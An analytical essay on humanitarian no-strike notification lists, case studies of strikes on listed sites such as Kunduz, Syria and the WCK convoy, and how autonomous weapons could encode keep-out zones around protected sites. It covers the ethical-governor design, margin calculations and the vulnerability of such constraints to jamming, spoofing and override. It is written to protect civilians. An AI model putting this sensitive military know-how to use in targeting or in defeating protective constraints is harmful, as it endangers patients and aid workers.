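Entries also stay on lists after they are no longer needed. In Yemen a temporary notice for an office or food distribution centre lasts at most three months unless the organisation renews it, but a permanent entry stays until the organisation asks OCHA to remove it. NRC finds that organisations are slower to remove sites than to add them, partly because they fear that removal will make a site more vulnerable. Removal can also reveal military information. If an armed group seizes a warehouse and the aid organisation promptly withdraws the entry, the group's enemy can guess why. Chatham House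 therefore favours removing outdated entries at regular intervals without giving reasons, so that no single removal stands out.

A long list can make the places missing from it look like legitimate targets. NRC advises aid groups to avoid the phrase "no-strike list", which gives the same impression, and to use "permanently notified sites" instead. OCHA has largely made this change in Yemen, although one diagram in its training slides still uses the old name.

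### A prototype and a common format

In 2020 USAID and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, began developing a notification system meant to work in any conflict. Lewis, whose organisation advised the project, describes a prototype in which each organisation updates its own entries in a standard format, chooses who receives them and can ask for a receipt. The system keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that shows whether old records have been altered. Organisations can use these records to calculate how many messages they sent to a military, what share it acknowledged and how long it took to respond. If the military acknowledges a smaller share than before, they can raise this at their next meeting with its officers.

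The ledger could prove that a military received the clinic's coordinates on a certain day, but not that they were right. The common format may be more useful, because each conflict now has its own forms and even simple data can be ambiguous. One of OCHA's Yemen slides specifies coordinates in degrees, minutes and seconds, then adds that decimal degrees are preferred. If someone writes a latitude of 15.30 decimal degrees and a clerk reads it as 15 degrees 30 minutes, the clinic's recorded position shifts about 22 kilometres north. Software could reject an entry without a stated format, or one whose coordinates for a clinic in Ibb fall outside the town.

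Lewis expects that, with a common format, militaries could also load notified sites into cockpit displays and the data links between units. Intelligence analysts could use the list when they study a person's movements. Analysts mostly look for links to known threats, so they may suspect someone who makes regular trips to an unmarked warehouse until they learn that it stores food aid.

### What a weapon would need from each entry

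An officer who sees a hospital marked as a dot on a map can use the satellite image beneath it to work out where the hospital ends, and can call someone if the record seems old. An autonomous weapon would have to get most of this information from the list entry itself. The table compares what the Yemen system and the US procedure provide.

| Detail | Yemen's permanent list | US no-strike procedure | Use in a weapon |
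|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Organisations supply GPS coordinates. The published rules do not mention an outline. | Analysts must record corner points in the database, but the minimum fields for a list include only a coordinate. | Avoiding the whole building or compound |
| Accuracy | Coordinates must be accurate, but the rules set no margin of error. | Nominations should state it. A list must at least show how analysts derived the coordinate. | Setting the safety margin |
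| Version | OCHA sends a new list every two weeks, with an effective date. | Commands record the date and reason when an entry's status changes. The minimum fields include no version number. | Detecting an outdated copy |
| Expiry date | The published rules set none for permanent sites. | Commands should encourage nominators to give an expected duration of occupancy. | Prompting a new check |

The US database can therefore hold a good outline of a site that is lost when someone exports a basic list. If a hospital compound is 300 metres long and its coordinate marks the front gate, a weapon that stays 100 metres from that point could still hit the wards at the far end. Rounding coordinates creates a similar risk. A latitude may be about 15 metres out if rounded to the nearest second, and more than 500 metres out if rounded to two decimal places of a degree. The US procedure requires no-strike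 sites to be located as accurately as targets, and it warns that coordinates from some coarser imagery are not reliable enough for automated tools.

A version number would let the crew or the weapon's software check before launch that the weapon has the latest list. Without one, they can't tell whether a drone's list was loaded before or after OCHA's Thursday update. A standard code for each site's function would also help, because the conditions for losing protection are stricter for a clinic than for a bakery.

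Expiry dates need more care, because a clinic may still be operating when its entry expires. If the software deletes expired entries automatically, an overlooked renewal form could expose patients to attack. For a fixed site, the expiry date should trigger a new check, and the weapon should keep avoiding the site until someone has completed that check. A convoy's entry can end once the organisation has confirmed that the trucks have arrived. If they are late, the entry has to last until they are safe, so the weapon needs either a generous time window or a radio link.

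Aid organisations would also have to agree to this use of their data. NRC wants every notification agreement to limit use of the information to the notification system's purposes. Loading the coordinates into weapons arguably fits those purposes, but it would put copies of the list in hundreds or thousands of drones, some of which the enemy will shoot down and examine. The enemy could then learn the location of a clinic that an aid organisation had withheld from it.

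## Why listed and notified sites were struck

Sites have been struck despite a correct entry on a no-strike list. Sometimes the people who fired never received the entry or failed to use it. In other cases the attackers very probably knew what they were hitting. An automatic check in a weapon could prevent many strikes of the first kind by supplying a location the crew lacks, but it could do little about deliberate attacks.

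Failures alone also can't show how often notification works. The public seldom hears about it when an officer checks a list and calls off a strike. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a UN liaison officer sat with the Israeli military and pointed out notified sites, with some success, according to an OCHA study that Aron Lund cites in a 2019 analysis for The Century Foundation. Mark Lowcock, then head of OCHA, said in 2018 that the Yemen system had largely spared aid operations from accidental harm.

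### The hospital in Kunduz

In late September 2015 the Taliban took most of Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan. On 29 September MSF sent the coordinates of its trauma hospital there to several US and NATO offices. The coordinates were correct, and the US military entered them properly in its no-strike database, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region. On 3 October a US aircraft destroyed the hospital and killed 42 people.

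General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence of errors in his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015). Afghan special forces planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters they believed insurgents were occupying, and asked for American air support. The aircraft was an AC-130 gunship, which circles a target and fires cannon from its side. It had taken off 69 minutes early to help other troops in an emergency, so its crew had missed the usual briefing and left without the no-strike data. Those troops turned out not to need the gunship, so it went to Kunduz. On the way, an electronics failure left the crew unable to send video or exchange electronic messages with headquarters.

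Near the city, the crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the target area, where the gunship's sensors were less accurate. An air controller on the ground read out the correct coordinates of the intelligence headquarters, but when the crew entered them, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The hospital was the nearest large building and roughly matched the description the Afghans had given, so the crew decided it was the target.

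The crew had several chances to correct the mistake. When the gunship returned to its normal orbit, the same coordinates lined up with the right building, but the crew trusted the description instead. They watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw no hostile activity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*. They also had doubts and repeatedly asked the ground team to confirm the target, according to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016). But the crew did not know what the building was, and the controller could not see it from where he was to check whether it was the one he wanted.

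One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram airfield. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF reached an officer at Bagram at 2:20, but the headquarters and the commander on the ground did not understand what had happened until 2:37. By then the gunship had stopped firing, after about 29 minutes. Campbell's investigators noted that the military had no single system for checking proposed targets against the list.

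According to CENTCOM (2016), the military has since verified the coordinates of MSF's and similar facilities in Afghanistan and begun loading the no-strike database onto aircraft in advance. Access to the database therefore no longer depends on a briefing or a working data link. The military also disciplined some of the people involved, mostly with reprimands, counselling and retraining, but found no war crime because none of them had known that the building was a hospital.

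One reason to be careful with this account is that the US military was investigating itself. *An environment conducive to mistakes?* (2019), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, also discusses whether wrong or biased readings of the law led to the errors. Its notes record that Afghanistan and NATO never published their own inquiries and that the full US investigation is no longer publicly accessible. They also cite a New York Times Magazine article about whether Afghan forces had wanted the hospital hit. This is possible, because the American commander on the ground relied mainly on Afghan information. But the controller passed on the coordinates of the intelligence headquarters, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hit the hospital. Even if some Afghan officers did want it hit, there is fairly strong evidence that the American crew did not know what they were firing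 at.

### The Syrian list

In April 2018, twelve aid organisations with sixty clinics in insurgent-held northwestern Syria joined OCHA's notification system. Lund reports that they did not trust the Syrian government or its ally Russia but hoped sharing coordinates would deter attacks and make them harder to excuse. A year later, Syrian and Russian forces began an offensive in the region.

The New York Times then compiled a list of 182 notified sites from five aid organisations' data and other groups' public statements. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria* reprints the Times's findings. Between April and December 2019, Russian or Syrian attacks damaged 27 of the sites (about one in seven), all of them hospitals or clinics.

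The list also contained errors. After The Times asked about its data, one organisation discovered that it had given OCHA the wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites. A pharmacist had recorded the coordinates, and OCHA had held them for eight months without questioning them. Russia's ambassador to the UN said that some entries were up to 10 kilometres off and that one listed hospital was a weapons store. The Times found some of his claims false but confirmed that at least three organisations had submitted wrong coordinates.

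In September 2019 the UN Secretary-General convened a Board of Inquiry to examine seven attacks. The Board later dropped one, on a hospital, because it did not meet the Secretary-General's criteria, according to EA WorldView. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, an ICRC teaching case, excerpts the Board's summary. The Board established that in three of the attacks, OCHA had emailed accurate coordinates to Russia months earlier. OCHA sent the location of one of these sites, a health centre in the village of Rakaya, in January 2019. On 3 May an explosion about 15 metres away put the centre out of service. Syria had told the Security Council that terrorists had taken over every health facility in Idlib province, but the Board received nothing to support this claim and found that the Rakaya centre was treating patients.

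Projectiles killed eleven people at the Nayrab refugee camp near Aleppo. The Board thought that Syrian opposition groups or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had probably fired the projectiles. OCHA had sent the camp's coordinates to Turkey and the US-led coalition, but the Board had no sign that the opposition groups ever received them. Those groups may have been aiming at the military airport 600 metres away or at a pro-government militia in the camp.

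The Board found it "highly probable" that Syria or its allies had carried out four of the attacks, and "plausible" that they had carried out a fifth. It never named Russia as an attacker, as The Moscow Times' *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia for Syria Hospital Attacks* (2020) reports. Its sample was also small compared with the dozens of attacks that had taken place. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* accuses the Board of ignoring the UN's own part in the failure. That seems only partly fair, because the Board criticised OCHA for leaving out some parties, not requiring receipts and giving little guidance on how to establish coordinates.

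Ignorance of the list can't explain the whole pattern of attacks, though a Syrian pilot could in theory have bombed a notified clinic unknowingly, since Russia may never have passed the list on. Physicians for Human Rights, an American organisation, corroborated 566 attacks on 348 Syrian medical facilities between March 2011 and May 2019, and attributed 90 per cent of them to the government or its allies. A UN commission of inquiry concluded that pro-government forces were attacking medical facilities deliberately, citing the absence of warnings and of nearby military objectives.

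### Did the list guide the attackers?

Some Syrian doctors feared that the list was helping the bombers find them. Munzer al-Khalil, who headed the health directorate in Idlib, said the bombing became heavier and more precise after medical facilities shared their coordinates. Lowcock asked the Security Council why anyone running a hospital would give its location to the UN "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". He pointed out that attackers had spared many listed sites that were not hospitals.

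Lowcock's observation suggests that the attackers were choosing hospitals, but it doesn't show how they found them. They could have used drones, informers or an ordinary map. They had been finding hospitals for years: the UN commission reported a marked increase in attacks on health care from October 2015, long before the sixty clinics joined. Lund notes that of about 120 attacks on Syrian health facilities in 2018, only a handful reportedly hit notified ones. Fadi al-Dairi, whose organisation supported 53 notified sites, assumed that the Syrian and Russian forces did not need the list.

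Counts from the 2019 offensive are difficult to interpret without knowing how many of the region's clinics were on the list and how many were not. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group with links to the opposition, counted 24 medical facilities that were attacked in the first four weeks, six of which had shared their coordinates. If a quarter of all clinics in the region had done so, six out of 24 is what one would expect from attackers who ignored the list. If only a tenth had, notified clinics were about three times as likely to be hit as the others.

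The counts may also be too low. An official of the Syrian American Medical Society gave Lund a list of 25 attacks and marked ten as attacks on notified facilities. He did not mark the one on the Rakaya health centre, although the Board found that OCHA had sent the centre's coordinates to Russia four months before the attack.

The errors in the list offer a better test. A hospital attacked in May 2019 was about 765 metres from its listed position, which was the site of an unrelated building. The Times found a similar error of about 240 metres when it investigated an air strike on a health centre that November. A pilot who used only the listed coordinates would have bombed the wrong place. The hospital's attackers must have obtained its exact position in some other way, although the list could have told them to look for a hospital in the area. One or two cases are not many, but they count against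 the theory that the list was the attackers' main guide.

Investigators could extend this test to every site with a wrong entry, including the 14 that belonged to one organisation. If bombs repeatedly fell on the false positions, the attackers were using the list. Researchers could also compare how often attackers hit each clinic before and after OCHA sent its coordinates, alongside clinics that never joined. The comparison would need to cover the same months for both groups, because a truce reduced the fighting and the 2019 offensive then increased the danger for everyone. It would also need to allow for differences between the groups, since some clinics joined under pressure from donors. Orders or target files from the Syrian air force, if any survive, could show more directly whether the attackers used the list.

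The evidence so far shows that the list gave clinics little protection. It does not show that the list caused more attacks, though the list may have improved the attackers' aim at some sites. Autonomous weapons would make such misuse easier, because a small change to the software could turn the file of coordinates that keeps a drone away from hospitals into a list of targets.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy

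On 1 April 2024 World Central Kitchen (WCK), a US aid organisation, collected food from a jetty in Gaza and escorted it to a warehouse. It had arranged the journey in detail with an Israeli liaison office, including the vehicles, the route and photographs of the staff. That night Israeli drones fired missiles at three of its cars and killed seven people. One was Australian, and Australia appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. He had no power to compel evidence, but he interviewed senior Israeli officers and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video, without sound. The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024) sets out his findings.

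The liaison office sent the plan to the Israeli army's Southern Command. The main order for the operation dealt mostly with the jetty, and the convoy's movements were in a separate annex that went out some hours later. The details never reached the brigade watching the convoy or the brigade's drone operators. The army could not say exactly where communication had failed, according to NBC Chicago.

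Locally hired guards joined the trucks on the way. One of them fired into the air from the top of a truck, and the brigade officer directing strikes thought Hamas was hijacking the convoy. The brigade asked the liaison office about the armed men. The office couldn't reach the convoy, so it contacted WCK's headquarters in the United States, which eventually received a text message from a worker in Gaza. These exchanges apparently continued after the missiles had hit.

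When the convoy reached the warehouse, the brigade asked for permission to strike the escort cars. Higher command refused because the cars were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander banned further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. A drone operator then wrongly concluded that a driver had put a gun into one of the WCK cars. When the cars drove away from the trucks, brigade staff decided that the order no longer covered them. The armed guards had left in another vehicle. A drone followed them to a second warehouse, but the brigade decided against a strike because there was too little time before they went inside.

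The missiles hit the three cars within about four minutes. After each of the first two hits, survivors moved to the next car. The cars had WCK's logo on their roofs, but the Israeli inquiry found that the drone operators could not see it at night. WCK maintains that the military could see its markings clearly. Binskin concluded that the attack was "not knowingly or deliberately directed against the WCK". He attributed the first death mainly to mistaken identification and the other six to a breach of the army's rules, because nobody had identified the targets afresh before the second and third strikes.

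More recent evidence makes it harder to call this only an information failure. In September 2026 The Guardian published interviews with Israeli officers, which appear in the Irish Examiner's *‘Guilt by association’*. Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who ordered the strikes, said the presence of armed men had made the whole convoy a target. He called the aid workers "not innocent because they were connected to Hamas" and said he would do the same again. Other officers said it was common to treat people as targets because of whom they had been near. One of them guessed that almost any officer in Mendel's place would have ordered the first strike.

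Mendel lost his post over the attack, so he has a reason to present his decision as normal policy. A senior officer from the original inquiry told The Guardian that Mendel had gone beyond the rules. But the brigade already knew it was watching an aid convoy. Its officers could have learned from the missing plan that the three cars belonged to WCK, but by Mendel's account that might not have stopped him. In August 2026 Israeli military prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation. The UK, Australia and Canada, three of the countries whose citizens had died, criticised that decision (The Irish Times, *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision*, 2026).

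In another case, the American aid group Anera repeatedly sent the Israeli military the coordinates of a house where some of its staff lived, and officials confirmed in October 2023 that they were processing them. On 8 March 2024 a strike on the house killed the Anera worker Mousa Shawwa, his six-year-old son and several neighbours. The Spokesman-Review's *Israel’s failure to hold its fire on aid groups*, which reprints a New York Times analysis, describes damage that points to a precision bomb. The military said that it had targeted a Hamas member who took part in the attack of 7 October 2023. It evidently meant to hit the house, but it is not clear whether the people who approved the strike knew that aid staff lived there.

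### Ambulances in Rafah and a school in Minab

In March 2025 Israeli troops hit ambulances, a fire truck and a UN vehicle in the southern Gaza city of Rafah and killed 15 Palestinians, including medical workers and a UN employee. According to the army's account, reported in Ben Kimon and Crissy's *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings* (2026), soldiers waiting in ambush first fired on a vehicle they took to belong to Hamas. About an hour later they heard that five vehicles were approaching at speed. The vehicles stopped nearby, people got out quickly, and the soldiers opened fire. About 15 minutes after that they fired on another vehicle.

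Ambulance crews normally drive fast, stop near casualties and jump out. An autonomous weapon whose target profile relied on that behaviour would make the same mistake. But the army also says its soldiers crushed the vehicles afterwards and covered the bodies with metal netting, and that six of the dead had links to Hamas. Prosecutors ordered a criminal investigation in August 2026, so it is too early to call the killings simply a misidentification.

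On the same day, they ordered an investigation into the deaths of two paramedics in Gaza City in January 2024. The army had coordinated the paramedics' journey to Hind Rajab, a six-year-old girl trapped in a car. A shell allegedly hit the ambulance after it arrived. The army cited apparent failures in how it had coordinated the journey.

In Minab, Iran, by contrast, the error was an outdated entry in the attacker's own target database. On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan 2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that Pentagon investigators, in an unreleased review, blamed outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. HuffPost's Greek edition (Σγούρδου 2026) relays CNN reporting that military personnel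 had ignored warnings about old data in the target database. Nobody seems to have intended to hit a school, but if personnel ignored such warnings, the failure was worse than an honest mistake.

### What an automatic check would have caught

An automatic check would probably have saved the hospital in Kunduz if it had compared the no-strike list with the position the guns were aimed at. Checking the coordinates the controller sent would have raised no alarm, because they were those of the intelligence headquarters, a legitimate target as far as the Americans knew. Shortly before firing, the crew knew the position they were aiming at well enough to send it to Bagram. But while the gunship was eight miles away, its error was more than 300 metres and the two buildings were only about 400 metres apart, so the same check could have failed. The list would also have had to be stored permanently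 on the aircraft, because the gunship took off early that night and so nobody loaded it.

The WCK cars would have been harder to protect this way. The convoy had left its agreed route, was running late, and was heading for Rafah instead of returning to WCK's welcome centre. Software given only the planned route and times might not have recognised it. Binskin recommended giving the Israeli military the GPS positions of aid vehicles, which an automatic check could track. But the brigade already had an order not to strike near aid convoys, and its officers decided it no longer applied. They could have lifted a software rule for the same reason, if they had the authority. Strikes in that area required the division commander's approval, so if only he could lift the rule, the brigade would at least have had to ask him.

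| Case | Most likely explanation | Main reason for doubt | Would an automatic check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Information failure | Two inquiries remain secret, and the Afghan forces' intentions are uncertain. | Probably, if the list was on board and the software checked the aim point |
| Notified clinics in Syria, 2019 | Mostly deliberate attack | Some coordinates were wrong, and Russia may not have shared the list with Syria. | No |
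| WCK convoy, 2024 | Information failure, then a decision to treat people near armed men as targets | Officers disagree about what the army's rules allowed. | Only if it could track the cars and the brigade could not lift it |
| Anera house, 2024 | Deliberate strike on the house | The officers may not have known that it was a notified site. | Only if nobody chose to lift it |
| Rafah, 2025 | Unclear | The criminal investigation is unfinished. | Not with a list of fixed sites |
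| Minab, 2026 | Information failure | Personnel reportedly ignored warnings about old data. | Only if somebody had listed the building as a school |

A check could also make it easier to establish why a listed site was struck. Jan Egeland, who advised the UN on Syria, argued that notification can work if attackers expect a loud and reliable investigation whenever they hit a listed site. If a weapon recorded every match with the list and every decision to lift the constraint, an officer who had lifted it could not plausibly claim ignorance. If the record showed no match, investigators would know to look for a wrong coordinate or an old list. But the military that fired the weapon would hold the record and decide what to release.

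## Encoding protected sites in an autonomous weapon

Once a military has a list of protected sites, turning it into a hard constraint takes little more than geometry. Consumer drones had similar constraints around airports for over a decade. It is harder to decide how wide a margin to leave around each site and what the weapon should do when its position estimate is poor or its list is old. Commanders also have to accept that the constraint will block some strikes they would otherwise order.

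### From a list to a blocked strike

Suppose a military wants a loitering munition to spare the hospitals on its no-strike list. The process has five steps:

1. Before launch, the crew loads the outline of every listed site in or near the operating area. If an entry gives only a single coordinate, somebody has to draw a circle around it that covers the whole compound.
2. The software widens each outline by a safety margin to make a keep-out zone.
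3. In flight, the target-selection software proposes a target, and the constraint software predicts where the weapon would hit.
4. If the predicted point of impact lies inside a keep-out zone, the constraint blocks the attack and the weapon goes back to searching.
5. If the attack goes ahead, the software repeats the comparison during the dive. If the target drives into a keep-out zone, the weapon aborts by climbing away or by crashing in a place the crew has chosen in advance.

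The last step works only until the weapon can no longer turn away. If that point comes three seconds before impact, a lorry at 50 kilometres an hour can still travel about 40 metres, so the margin has to allow for that distance.

A drone can easily store a long list. If each of the 28,000 objects on the Yemen list had an outline with 20 corner points, the file would take up less than 10 megabytes.

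### Arkin's ethical governor

The constraint works best as a layer separate from target selection, so that a mistake in selecting a target does not also affect the constraint. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues published the first full design for such a layer in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines at a safe speed.

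*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the governor as an add-on component between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the robot's software proposes lethal force, the governor first turns sensor readings, maps and orders into logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It then compares these statements with prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and with obligations to attack, which come only from the rules of engagement.

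The governor lets an attack proceed only if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Otherwise the robot does not fire, which the designers call the null response. If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least civilian harm. It still blocks the attack if even the best combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance.

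A prohibition can be simple. Under the rule for cultural property, the governor blocks an attack if the robot has identified a target and that target is close to a cultural landmark.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. In one, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where it was allowed to attack. The team had set the drone's other software to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent a strike. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another simulation, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected bomb-release positions that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, though the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

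These simulations tested the governor's logic but not the robot's perception, because the software was given the locations of the enemy and the cemetery. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the robot could identify targets accurately, a task they described as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. In a 2007 report that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes (Schneier, in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*), Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

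The cemetery rule depends much less on perception than the rest of the design because it mainly needs two positions and a distance. A military could build keep-out zones without solving the harder problems of a complete ethical governor.

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, objects to the comparison with Watt's governor. Someone who fits a governor to a steam engine wants the engine to run at a steady speed. The people who design and use an armed robot also want it to win battles, so they have an interest in weakening its governor. Matthias concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. That seems right for a belligerent that wants to hit hospitals. But after Kunduz, the US military began loading its no-strike list onto aircraft in advance to prevent accidents. A military that wants to avoid such accidents has some reason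 to keep a governor working.

Matthias also warned that engineers could regulate the ethics of the battlefield piecemeal, out of public view. The governor's handling of proportionality seems especially open to this criticism. The 2009 design used a table that set five levels of military necessity against four levels of civilian damage, and it permitted high damage at the top level of necessity. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, who teach political theory and law, argue in Asia Times that such numbers make a qualitative legal judgement look precise. A keep-out zone avoids this problem because it does not weigh patients' lives against a target's value.

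Arkin's team later added an "ethical adaptor", which restricts a robot's weapons after it has caused more harm than expected. After each strike, the adaptor compares the estimated civilian harm with the harm detected by sensors or reported by troops on the ground. Unexpected harm raises a running score that the designers call "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. As the score rises, the adaptor disables weapons, starting with the most destructive, and at the maximum score it disables all of them until people have reviewed what happened. An operator may be able to override these restrictions, but would have to accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

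A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, so the adaptor would help only if the score carried over to other drones. The score is also designed to rise more slowly on missions of high military necessity, which weakens the restriction on the missions that commanders most want to continue.

### How large the margin has to be

The width of a keep-out zone depends on the size of the site, the reach of the weapon's effects and the accuracy of its navigation. For a circular site:

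keep-out radius = site radius + radius of weapon effects + 3.72 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the position error along each axis, north–south and east–west. If the two errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the total error exceeds *k* standard deviations with probability e^(−k²/2). At *k* = 3.72, this probability is 1 in 1,000. The margin is more cautious than this figure implies, because only errors towards the site matter. If the crew aimed exactly at the edge of the zone, the effects would reach the site at most about once in 10,000 times.

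In this illustrative example, which does not describe any real weapon, a hospital compound has a radius of 80 metres and the weapon's effects reach 50 metres. A navigation error of 5 metres adds a margin of 18.6 metres, so the keep-out radius is 80 + 50 + 18.6, or about 149 metres. If jamming raises the error to 60 metres, the radius grows to about 353 metres.

If 300 such sites are placed at random in an area of 100 square kilometres, some keep-out zones overlap, so adding up their areas would count some ground twice. Ignoring edge effects, the expected share of the area closed to attack is 1 − e^(−nπR²/A), where *n* is the number of sites, *R* the keep-out radius and *A* the total area.

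| Navigation error (σ) | Keep-out radius | Share of the area closed to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 130 m | 15% |
| 5 m | 149 m | 19% |
| 20 m | 204 m | 33% |
| 60 m | 353 m | 69% |
| 100 m | 502 m | 91% |

The hospitals themselves cover only about 6 per cent of the area. At an error of 60 metres, most of the closed ground is closed because nobody can be sure where the weapon will land.

Real hospitals, schools and clinics cluster in towns rather than being scattered at random, so a real constraint would close more of the town centre and less of the countryside. That could hamper the military more, because fighting over a town puts many targets in the same streets as the clinics.

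If the military let errors exceed the margin once in 20 times instead of once in 1,000, the share closed under jamming would fall only from 69 to 51 per cent. A smaller warhead makes a larger proportional difference when navigation is good. Reducing the reach of its effects from 50 metres to 10 would cut the share closed from 19 to about 11 per cent at a 5-metre error, but only from 69 to 60 per cent at a 60-metre error. A military that wants to limit the share closed under jamming should therefore spend first on better navigation.

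Many of the blocked strikes would have been lawful, since the law does not forbid every attack on a tank 300 metres from a hospital. A commander might accept losing a fifth of the area when navigation is good, but will come under heavy pressure to switch the constraint off when interference closes two-thirds of it during a battle. Procedures for authorised override can limit that pressure but not remove its cause.

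### Why DJI dropped its no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company that makes many of the world's consumer drones, gave up a similar constraint in peacetime. It introduced geofencing in 2013, when few rules covered such drones. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user and would not enter restricted airspace (Fortune, 2015). From 2015, users with verified accounts could unlock some zones themselves.

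In January 2015 a drone that officials believed to be a DJI model crashed at the White House. DJI then issued an update that blocked flights over Washington and more than 10,000 airports. But most owners did not have to install it, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015), so their drones could keep flying without the new map.

Ten years later, DJI turned its compulsory zones into warnings. It began the change in Europe in 2024 and extended it to the United States from 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025), then to its remaining markets from November (DroneDJ, *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge*, 2025). The app still displays a warning near an airport, but the pilot can take off anyway.

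One reason was that the restrictions blocked legitimate flights. DJI's map did not always match national rules, and DroneDJ describes commercial operators and emergency responders who had official clearance but still waited hours or days for an unlock code. A guide for public safety agencies, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, included a model letter for asking DJI to lift the restrictions.

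DJI also argued that the operator has final responsibility for following the rules. The US aviation regulator told Popular Science that it does not require manufacturers to install geofencing (*New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*). Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, thought the change could have an enormous impact, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions (IDGA's *DJI removes key flight restriction software in US*).

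A military could use the same argument about responsibility to justify replacing a hard constraint with a warning. The argument is much weaker for an autonomous weapon, because a drone pilot who sees a warning can turn back, but nobody may be watching when the weapon selects a hospital as a target. DJI could also point to other safeguards, including a system that broadcasts a drone's identity so that the authorities can trace its operator. The public would have no comparable system to rely on if a belligerent turned off its keep-out zones.

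### When the position is uncertain

Belligerents commonly interfere with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the signals. The receiver can detect the loss, and the software can then increase σ and widen the keep-out zones. Spoofing supplies false signals, so the receiver may still report an error of 5 metres when its position is wrong by hundreds of metres. A margin based on the reported error then gives the hospital almost no protection.

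The best defence is to compare satellite navigation with an independent source, such as motion sensors or a camera whose images the software matches with stored images of the ground. If the positions differ by more than their expected errors, the software should treat the position as uncertain. Image matching is already in use. Ukrainian experts found stored terrain images in a Russian drone's computer after an attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

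Motion sensors work without outside signals, but their errors accumulate. If the error starts at 5 metres and grows by 10 metres a minute, it reaches 60 metres in under six minutes. In the worked example, the share of the area closed to attack would rise from 19 to 69 per cent in that time. The software therefore has to recalculate the zones throughout the flight.

A large enough targeting error rules out any attack. If software had added the Kunduz gunship's error of more than 300 metres to the hospital's keep-out zone, the zone would probably also have covered the intelligence headquarters. The crew would then have had to hold fire on both buildings until the aircraft came closer.

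An autonomous weapon that passes this limit needs a safe default. It could circle while it tries to recover its position, or hand control back to an operator if the radio link still works. If neither is possible, it could disarm its warhead before it comes down. Flying to a chosen crash site is less reliable, because the weapon may not find it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) includes deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls such weapons may need, along with limits on targets, time, place and effects.

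If a weapon holds fire by default when it cannot reliably determine its position, an enemy can stop it by interfering with its navigation. Some commanders will therefore want it to continue attacking. But without a reliable position, the weapon cannot apply a keep-out zone defined by coordinates, so a commander who allows it to continue has in effect removed the constraint, even if the no-strike list is still on board.

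### Old lists and moving convoys

A no-strike list can be out of date before the weapon launches. Under OCHA's two-week cycle in Yemen, a new clinic could wait more than a fortnight for its entry to take effect, so an hour-long drone flight would add little to the delay. Flight time and storage matter more for weapons that wait, such as a drone stored in a container near the front for months. If its crew loaded the list when the container arrived, it will lack every hospital that has opened since.

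A radio link lets headquarters send changes to the list of protected sites during the flight, but interference can cut it. The software should therefore treat additions and removals differently, because a missed addition could kill patients, while a missed removal only rules out an attack that might have been lawful. A weapon could accept new keep-out zones in flight but leave removals until it is back with its crew. Even additions need authentication, or an enemy could shield its own command post by sending a false entry that marks it as a hospital.

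This still does not help when additions to the list never reach the weapon. The military could set a maximum age for the list, after which the weapon may not attack at all.

Convoys need keep-out zones that move. Under a system like Yemen's, the weapon could store the planned route and timetable. If the trucks travel at 40 kilometres an hour and could be up to half an hour early or late, the software would have to protect the road for 20 kilometres ahead of and behind the planned position. If the weapon instead received the convoy's position every minute, the trucks would move at most about 670 metres between reports.

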